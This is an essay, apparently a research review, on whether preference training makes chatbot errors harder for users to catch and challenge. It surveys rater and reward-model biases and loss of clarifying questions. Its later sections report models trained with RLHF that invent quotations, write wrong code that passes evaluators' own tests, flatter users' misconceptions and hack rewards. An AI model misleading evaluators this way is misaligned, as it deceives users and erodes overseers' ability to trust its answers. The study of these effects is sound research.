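Users also left many errors unchallenged before preference-trained chatbots existed. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied a bot that made small talk with Amazon Alexa customers. The bot used GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on empathetic conversations. They describe no preference training. In a random sample of 100 of the bot's turns, 53 contained an error, such as ignoring what the user had just said or making a strange assumption. Users expressed dissatisfaction immediately after only eight of the 53, or 15%. Some users responded by explaining things to the bot, such as what cleaning a room involves.

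So users can let the great majority of errors pass even when nobody has trained the model to please them. That rate can't serve as a baseline for modern chatbots, because a clumsy remark in small talk does the listener no harm, while a wrong dosage might. Still, people also let errors pass when talking to each other, and silence after a model's errors is not in itself evidence that training has made users less alert.

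### Reading the next message as a verdict

Fact-checking answers is slow, so researchers often infer from the user's next message whether the previous answer was good. The best-known example is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. David Deming, one of the researchers, writes in his newsletter forklightning that GPT-5 classified individual messages for user satisfaction, among other things, with up to ten earlier messages as context. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*, each interaction was labelled good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message.

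eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that good interactions had become increasingly common, and that by mid-2025 they outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. But a model can score higher on a measure like this when users miss its errors. If every user replies to the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, and every reply without an objection counts as good, the old model has 7.5 good interactions for each bad one. The more accurate model has 14.2. The model with harder-to-find errors leaves the most errors unchallenged and has the highest ratio, 14.6.

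The real ratios also vary by subject in a way that fits this concern. eDiscovery Today reports a ratio of seven to one for self-expression and the lowest ratios for multimedia and technical help. Errors are easy to notice in technical help, which again drew many complaints, while a conversation about someone's feelings contains little that could be false. But the models may simply be better at conversation than at code, and the ratios can't distinguish between the two explanations.

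In a passage that National Review quotes, Chatterji and colleagues write that messages seeking information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in direct feedback from users. This agreement suggests that the classifier at least partly measures satisfaction. But people who ask for information often don't know the answer, so they may be sincerely satisfied with a wrong one, and then neither the classifier nor direct feedback would reveal the error.

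People find these judgments hard too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations. Human annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.46 on a conversation's topic and 0.13 on the quality of the interaction. Random mistakes largely cancel out over millions of messages, so the upward trend could still be real, unless users also became terser or more polite over the same period.

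#### Rules that depend on wording

The rules in other studies show how such mistakes arise. Nam and colleagues, who studied Google's coding assistant, let a smooth move to the next step count as a sign of satisfaction, but a developer who goes on to ask for comments on a function may not have noticed that the function is wrong. They also treated an apology in the assistant's next answer as a sign that the user had been unsatisfied. This is sensible for studying a single assistant, but it would distort a comparison between models, because preference training can change how readily a model apologizes. Two users could type the same message and receive different labels because only one of the assistants apologized.

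*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) measures satisfaction partly by vocabulary, treating words such as "no," "not" and "don't" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. It also uses a quality score from a language model. But "don't use an external library" may be an ordinary instruction, and people also thank assistants for wrong answers.

Even a genuine complaint may not be about the answer just before it. See and Manning found that 28% of complaints about repetition followed a turn in which the annotator found no error. They suggest that these users had heard the same thing earlier, perhaps from a different Alexa bot.

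#### Testing the shortcut against users' own reports

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a user's next message reveals about whether the previous answer dissatisfied them. It used data from *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), a study of people who used ChatGPT for practical help and marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The English part contains 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 17.8% came directly after a marked answer. The task was to pick out these messages.

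Saito and colleagues scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

| What the method saw | Small fine-tuned model (BERT-small) | GPT-5.1, no examples |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | 33.1% | 25.9% |
| The assistant's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% |
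| The answer and the user's message | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| The user's previous message and current one | 33.2% | 23.7% |

The best method beat guessing by only about 15 percentage points. GPT-5.1 scored close to chance when it was given both the answer and the reply, the natural setup for an automated judge. Saito and colleagues suggest that it misclassified ordinary changes of subject as unhappiness. The small model did about as well from the assistant's answer alone as from the user's reply, so the reply seems to have added little information beyond the answer.

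The data set is small, and messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so these scores are rough. The task also leaves out people who were so dissatisfied that they stopped writing. For some methods, comparing a message with the user's previous one helped in English, but the benefit was not clear in the much smaller Polish, Spanish and Japanese samples.

A satisfaction score is a poor substitute for a count of pushback, because dissatisfaction and objections don't always occur together. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, received them, and wrote "5 more." Almost anyone would read that message as a sign of interest, but the user had marked the list as dissatisfying. In the Japanese data, a user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme and named the right one. That is a clear challenge, yet the user hadn't marked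 the answer as dissatisfying.

Users can also become more doubtful without visibly acting on it. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged possible problems in answers, such as overconfidence or invented facts. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of AI's potential harms, and one wrote that chatbots might be inaccurate more often than they had thought. But this awareness did not necessarily change their behaviour in any discernible way. An investigator who compares two models using only chat records, without asking users which errors they noticed, could therefore miss a difference in how much users trust them.

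## Checking what raters reward and how answers change

Chat records show how users react to answers, but not how training shaped those answers. Preference training could make errors easier to miss, but two things would have to happen. Raters, or the reward models that stand in for them, would have to favor features other than correctness, such as an assertive tone, and optimization would then have to make those features more common in the model's answers. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly without observing ordinary users, so their results are evidence of how answers change but only indirect evidence of how people reply.

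### What human raters reward

An assertive tone can make raters miss errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error as a more careful standard. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors, more so in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts.

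These crowdworkers were told to look for errors, so they failed at the *detect* step in the pushback formula. The researchers concede that their own annotations were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were testing.

Texts that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher quality scores. Other crowdworkers gave these scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the correlation with assertiveness was 0.68. Assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may tend to sound assertive. In a separate set of 900 texts, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

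Raters seem to dislike expressed doubt more than they like expressed certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public datasets of answer comparisons for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters most often chose plain statements with neither kind of phrase, such as "It's Nouakchott".

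These differences are small, and raters who rejected hedged answers may partly have been choosing the more accurate ones. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the confident ones 53%.

Still, removing a hedge can make people less likely to check an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capitals with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedge, but relied on the AI about 90% of the time whether the opening was plain or expressed certainty.

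That effect is much larger than the one in Biswas and Lin's chat records, where users checked hedged answers only slightly more often. Chat records don't show when users look something up elsewhere, so they could understate the effect of a hedge. The experiment could also exaggerate it, because participants had nothing else to judge the answers by.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much 23 features of answers matter when raters compare them. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then fit a statistical model to predict from the labels which answer the rater had picked. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Sounding authoritative ranked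 second in the main analysis, ahead of being truthful, though the ranking changed with the setup.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters prefer a truthful answer to a persuasive false one. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they generated 4,096 answers agreeing with it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared this answer with a truthful one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who had stated the misconception, so flattery can't easily explain their mistakes. More likely, they could not tell which explanation was true, and a user reading the same answer would have the same difficulty.

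### How a mild bias becomes a steady incentive

A six-point effect sounds harmless, but a reward model turns it into a fixed bonus. Suppose two answers are equally accurate and differ only in tone, and raters pick the authoritative one in 56 of 100 comparisons. Let g be that answer's lead in reward score. Under the pairwise loss, each comparison it wins pushes g up in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and each comparison it loses pushes g down in proportion to σ(g). When g is zero, both pushes equal 0.5, so the 56 wins outweigh the 44 losses and g rises. It stops rising when

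56 × (1 − σ(g)) = 44 × σ(g),

which gives σ(g) = 0.56 and g = log(56/44), or about 0.24.

Learning this bonus lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.686, so it barely improves the reward model's predictions. But the raters disagreed with one another almost half the time, while the reward model adds 0.24 for an authoritative tone every time. If the starting model uses each tone half the time, the ideal solution changes the odds from 1 to

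(56/44)^(1/β),

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model.

| β | Share of authoritative answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.04 | 99.8% |

The trained model reproduces the raters' mild preference only when β is 1. Real training usually ends well before reaching the ideal solution, and reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so the table illustrates the direction of the effect better than its size.

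If raters recognize errors, their preference for correct answers can outweigh the bonus for an authoritative tone. When they pick a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, correctness adds about 1.39 points. On a question they can hardly check, they might pick the right answer only 52% of the time, and correctness then adds only 0.08. If the two bonuses simply add, an authoritative wrong answer scores 0.16 points more than a plain right one. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution makes the wrong answer five times as likely as the right one, if the two were equally likely at the start. The incentive to sound right is therefore strongest on questions that raters can't check, and many users won't be able to check those either.

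The preference for longer answers is a real example of a mild bias growing. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three sets of comparisons in which the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. One set contained human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, and the scores of the reward model trained on it had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Rebalancing the data removed the correlation but also cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned was apparently to favor longer answers.

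The researchers then trained a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On the same questions, its answers grew from an average of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length, compared with 27% for general conversation and 53% for technical questions. In a separate run, the researchers based the reward only on a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO.

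Longer answers could reduce pushback by including more useful evidence or by making an error harder to notice among correct details. They could also increase it by giving users more claims to dispute. Singhal and colleagues did not test how readers responded.

### What current reward models reward

Those findings come from old data and models, and some of the biases have since changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models. Four were at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. The fifth was an older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. In their test, it gave average scores of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges.

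Fein and colleagues isolated the effect of hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers to questions with known solutions. All five reward models tended to score direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also made the models less likely to rank it above a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Because the researchers knew which answers were right, this result avoids the main weakness of the evidence from raters' choices, which is that the hedged answers may have been worse.

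The reward models also matched confidence to accuracy poorly. Fein and colleagues labeled answers as low, medium or high confidence and recorded which label earned the highest score. The correlation between the favored label and whether the reward model ranked the right answer first ranged from almost zero to 0.35. A language model trained on such scores has only a weak incentive to sound less confident when it is likely to be wrong.

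The bias toward long answers has partly reversed. On school mathematics problems, the older reward model favored right answers padded to an average of 477 words. Several newer ones penalized the padding, sometimes so much that they scored a shorter wrong answer above a long right one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other superficial features that reward models can exploit, including paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!"

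A reward model may also favor a user's mistake over an answer it would otherwise rank first. Fein and colleagues took questions on which each reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues shows that scores can depend heavily on how a correction is written. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreement, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

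These findings concern scores, mostly on questions with verifiable answers. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model to see whether it picked up the biases. The leading laboratories' reward models may also behave differently.

### Whether the biases reach the trained model

Early comparisons suggest that preference training can make models express more certainty. Zhou and colleagues prompted three related GPT-3 models to express their confidence. The base and SFT models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in a similar way, but the chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

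Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the two models differed in much more than RLHF. Command's high ratings also show that a model can be rated well with a more modest tone.

A newer experiment found no increase in confidence from ordinary RLHF. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model using one of the reward models that had penalized hedging. The model's stated confidence and its accuracy stayed where they had been before training. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty for length:

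new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

| Measure | No length penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The length penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalizing length discourages hedging. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points.

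The theorem by Shapira and colleagues suggests a possible reason why the reward model's bias against hedges had no visible effect without the length penalty. Training can only reweight answers that the starting model already gives, and this model had been trained to follow instructions. If it seldom hedged, there was little hedging left to remove. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment measured the model's stated confidence, which may not track the tone of its everyday answers. Still, the experiment shows that knowing a reward model's bias is not enough to predict what training will do.

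Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. When they generated 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the selected answers agreed less with users' mistaken beliefs than a single random answer did. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. The same reward model increased or reduced some kinds of sycophancy, depending on the starting model and the method.

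### What happens to the model's own questions

Preference training may also change how often a model checks that it has understood the user. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of "grounding acts" that people use to establish a shared understanding: follow-up questions to get more information ("Are you happy about the new position?"), clarifying questions to check what someone meant ("Oh, like a head girl?"), and acknowledgments to show understanding ("I see").

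The main tests used 100 conversations in which crowdworkers who had completed a tutorial offered emotional support to other crowdworkers. At each of the supporter's turns, a language model received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages. Because every model responded to the same conversations, differences between the models can't come from users bringing different problems.

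| Who wrote the message | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 7B after SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama 7B after SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 7B after SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

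Follow-up questions fell by a fifth to a quarter in all three comparisons. Acknowledgments and clarifying questions showed no consistent pattern. DPO made Mistral's acknowledgments more common, and clarifying questions increased slightly in two of the three comparisons, although they were too rare to measure precisely. For Llama, Shaikh and colleagues report that the three acts fell by an average of 12.1% with DPO and 7.0% with PPO, but the PPO average includes a rise in clarifying questions.

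More DPO training also made Mistral worse at choosing when to use each act. The researchers saved ten checkpoints during training and measured how well each one agreed with the human supporters, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions. These correlations describe when the model used each act rather than how often, so acknowledgments could become more common while matching human practice less well. SFT showed no such trend.

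This evidence comes from ten checkpoints of a single training run. There is also no single correct moment to ask a follow-up question. When two mental health professionals independently continued the same conversations, their agreement on follow-up questions was only about 0.36, where 1 is perfect, though this was still well above the models' scores. The researchers also started DPO from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with people, so some of the drop from SFT to DPO could be because that checkpoint scored high by chance. That would not explain the steady decline during DPO.

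The training data are a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic comparisons used to train Mistral, 13.77% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. As with tone, this modest imbalance could become a steady incentive against asking questions. Comparing single replies also puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because they delay the answer and their benefit appears only in the next reply, which the judge doesn't see.

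### How a presumptive answer might affect objections

Skipping these questions means assuming that the model has understood. For example, a university might have separate deadlines for domestic and international students, and someone might ask an assistant when applications close. If the assistant first asks which group the applicant belongs to, the applicant learns that the answer depends on it. If it just replies "Friday," an international applicant who doesn't know about the other deadline has no obvious reason to object, even if Friday is wrong for them. This would resemble the "silent mismatch" that Potts and Sudhof describe.

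Shaikh and colleagues compared what models wrote and did not measure how users replied, so the claim that an answer like this draws fewer objections is an inference. Their conversations were about emotional support, where a follow-up question often shows interest and may have little to do with preventing a factual error.

Fewer questions could also lead to more pushback, because a model that stops asking what users mean will probably misunderstand them more often, and some will say so. Shaikh and colleagues expect appropriate clarification to reduce the need for later repair, which implies that removing it should increase corrections. That would depend on whether users know enough to recognize the mistake. Someone who asks for a chart of sales by month and gets one by year will notice at once, but the international applicant may not find out until the deadline has passed.

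Pushback rates also depend on how researchers count replies. If the assistant asks "Domestic or international?" and the user replies "International", the reply prevents an error without checking or challenging an answer, so it would not count as pushback under Biswas and Lin's scheme. A low pushback rate could therefore result from a model asking good questions that resolve misunderstandings early, or from a model asking none and users never noticing the misunderstandings.

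### Rewards that favor doubt

Preference data and rewards can also be changed to make answers more open to checking. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' penalty for hedging without retraining the models. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged from direct answers and removed it before each model calculated its score. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. After the change, each model still scored direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but scored hedged wording higher where it had ranked them incorrectly. This is roughly what a user would want, although the researchers did not test whether people checked the answers more carefully.

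Telling a model to ask more questions is less reliable. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, follow-ups rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, far above the human rate. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2%, but their timing matched the human supporters' slightly worse than chance. They suggest adding grounding acts to the training data, or training reward models on several turns of conversation so that a question can be rewarded for leading to a better answer.

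Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes several such rewards. A reward for correctness alone ignores stated confidence, so it favors neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. Another reward depends on both. If p is the chance that an answer is right, c is the confidence the model states and k is a positive constant, the expected reward is

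E(c, p) = [(pk + 1) log(ck + 1) − ck] / [(k + 1) log(k + 1) − k].

For any given p, this is highest when c equals p, so a model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. Yet the paper classifies the reward as biased toward overconfidence, because it penalizes understating confidence more than overstating it. With k at 10, a model that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.351 if it states 50% confidence, 0.317 if it states 80%, and 0.280 if it states 20%. Overstating its confidence by 30 points therefore lowers the reward only about half as much as understating it by 30 points. If training stops before the model reaches the optimum, the model may remain somewhat overconfident, even though the reward was meant to make it report its uncertainty accurately.

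## Comparing a model before and after preference training

A biased reward or a more confident tone lowers pushback on errors only if it leads people to miss or ignore more of them. Researchers can test this by showing people answers from the same model before and after preference training and counting how many wrong answers they accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found a large increase after training. Critics later found serious faults in how the team had trained the models. A separate study followed two open models through each stage of training, using language models instead of human readers.

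### An experiment with human evaluators

The experiment used two tasks, answering reading questions and solving programming problems. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as right only if it passed every test for its problem.

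Both starting models had already been through SFT. Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO, using one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward for reading.** A reward model learned to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions.
- **General reward for reading.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two models.
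- **Programming reward.** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming reward stood in for a human checker because no large collection of human verdicts on programs was available. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49, so passing simple tests predicted approval better than correctness did.

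Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and never saw the same question twice. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a training round, including some who agreed blindly with the model. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than ordinary users.

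| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models hardly became more accurate. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged their answers less accurately than random guessing would have.

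Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Challenge rates can fall simply because a better model's remaining errors are subtler, and this restriction guards against that. The control is tighter for reading questions than for programming questions. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so both versions gave the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed, whereas two wrong programs can contain quite different bugs.

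The sampling plan implies that each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions. If each answer received one independent verdict, the increases would have a margin of error of about ±13 points, so their direction is much more certain than their size. The increase in mistaken verdicts affected 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, though the programming result came from only ten evaluators and barely reached statistical significance.

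### Which part of pushback the experiment measures

These evaluators had to examine every answer and give a verdict, so the experiment measures only the *detect* term in the pushback formula, not *look* or *speak*.

Evaluators tried just as hard to check the model's answers after preference training as before. For both versions, they used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

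If the rates at which users look and speak stay the same in real use, the challenge rate on wrong answers falls in proportion to detection. With the task-specific reward, detection fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, which would reduce the challenge rate by 41%. Users who had challenged 15% of wrong answers would then challenge about 9%. The challenge rate would fall by 44% with the general reward and by 26% in programming. All the detection figures are somewhat too high, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as rejecting the answer.

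Perhaps the trained models simply made evaluators more willing to accept anything. The published rates suggest otherwise. Accepted wrong answers count toward both the approval rate and the rate of mistaken verdicts, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

approval rate − mistaken verdicts = accuracy × (2 × share of right answers accepted − 1).

After preference training, approval of answers to the reading questions rose by 9.4 points with the general reward and 6.0 points with the task-specific reward. Approval of programming answers rose by 14.3 points. If accuracy on the reading questions stayed near 50%, the share of right answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 points with the task-specific reward. That share hardly changed in programming. The extra approvals therefore went almost entirely to wrong answers.

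### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about the effects of open-access publishing, the starting model defended the wrong option with general remarks about how publishers might save money. The trained model defended the same option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model also contradicted itself more, sometimes arguing for one option and then choosing the other.

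The trained programming model often wrote wrong programs that passed all of the evaluator's own three to five tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, an evaluator wrongly accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the starting model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

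Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for true correctness, to test whether reinforcement learning itself caused these changes. Evaluators judged answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", because the model was not rewarded for improving its arguments. The result suggests that the flawed rewards were the main cause of the changes.

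### Faults in the training

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this after examining the code and rerunning some of the training.

In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check the argument against the text, so they could judge it on little besides how plausible it sounded. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs without the story, but readers could easily take the omission for shorthand because the table leaves the story out of every other reading input too.

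The language model also had too little information. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% no longer contained enough to determine the right answer. A model in that position usually has to guess, and it can earn a higher reward only by defending its guess more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

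They then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. They also ran Llama 3.1 with the new prompts but without the full story. In each run they looked for reward hacking, defined here as the reward rising while accuracy falls.

| Training run | Story provided | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
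|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately the original set-up | Shortened for the language model, none for the reward model | Fell somewhat | Yes |
| New model and prompts only | As above | Little better than guessing | No |
| All repairs | Full story for both | Rose from 49% to 72% | No |

The last two rows show that the full story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking had already disappeared without it, so the newer model or the somewhat different prompts must have been enough to remove it. This makes the original result look fragile. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement in the critique's summary that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking.

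#### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues report that the original authors replied that they had built the flaws into the reward models deliberately, because real evaluators also work with shortened texts and limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either.

The reply is partly convincing. Most people take around 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, and many raters of chatbot answers never open the source document. But the judges in the earlier study had other ways to assess an argument, such as a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues also never explained in their paper that they had withheld the story on purpose. Their reading experiment is best treated as evidence about training with judges who can't see the source text, and only some preference data is collected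 that way.

#### What the critique leaves open

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings and did not ask people to judge the new answers. So they showed that the repaired model makes fewer errors, but not whether people catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Suppose the repaired training had raised the false positive rate by as much as Wen and colleagues found with the general reward. Before training, the model would get 51 of 100 questions wrong and evaluators would accept 46.7% of those answers, or about 24. After training, it would get 28 wrong and they would accept 70.2%, or about 20. Evaluators would accept fewer wrong answers in total, even though they would be much more likely to accept each one. They would accept more than before training only if the false positive rate exceeded 85%.

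The critique weakens the programming result least. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result supports the general point that a reward with the same blind spots as a human checker can teach a model to exploit them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference data, because the reward came from two automatic tests and not from anyone's preferences.

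A newer experiment suggests that a judge with full information can still be misled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model solved competition-style mathematics problems and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole visible solution, so it lacked only skill. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that accepted the answer. In the baseline runs, which had no critic to point out flaws, the reward kept rising while the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy reached about 73% and then declined. No people took part, but users who know less than the model are in the same position as this judge.

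### A score for how well explanations expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that their developers had trained in the usual way. It defines error verifiability as how well the justification given with an answer helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and a model says the original price was $48. Without an explanation, the answer looks plausible. If the model explains that 20% of $40 is $8, a reader may notice that it took the percentage of the wrong price, a mistake that a vaguer explanation might hide.

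A rater first judges each answer alone, and then a rater judges it together with its justification. Answers are divided into four cells by whether the answer is right and whether the first verdict is right. Each cell's score is the share of second verdicts that are correct. For the open model Tülu 3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores before and after DPO were as follows.

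| The answer | Verdict on the answer alone | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| **Balanced score** | | **0.854** | **0.823** |

The balanced score is the average of the four cells, weighted equally. A score of 0.5 matches random guessing, and 1 means raters always reach the right verdict when they have the justification. Equal weights stop a rater from scoring well just by trusting a good model. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but gets a balanced score of 0.5.

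The first row matters most for pushback because it covers wrong answers that looked right to raters before they saw the explanation. Once they saw it, raters caught 71.7% of these errors after SFT and 60.2% after DPO.

#### Language models as raters

The raters in these tests were three small commercial language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could reason briefly before judging when they saw only the answer, but had to judge immediately when they also saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it matched human judgments best in a separate study.

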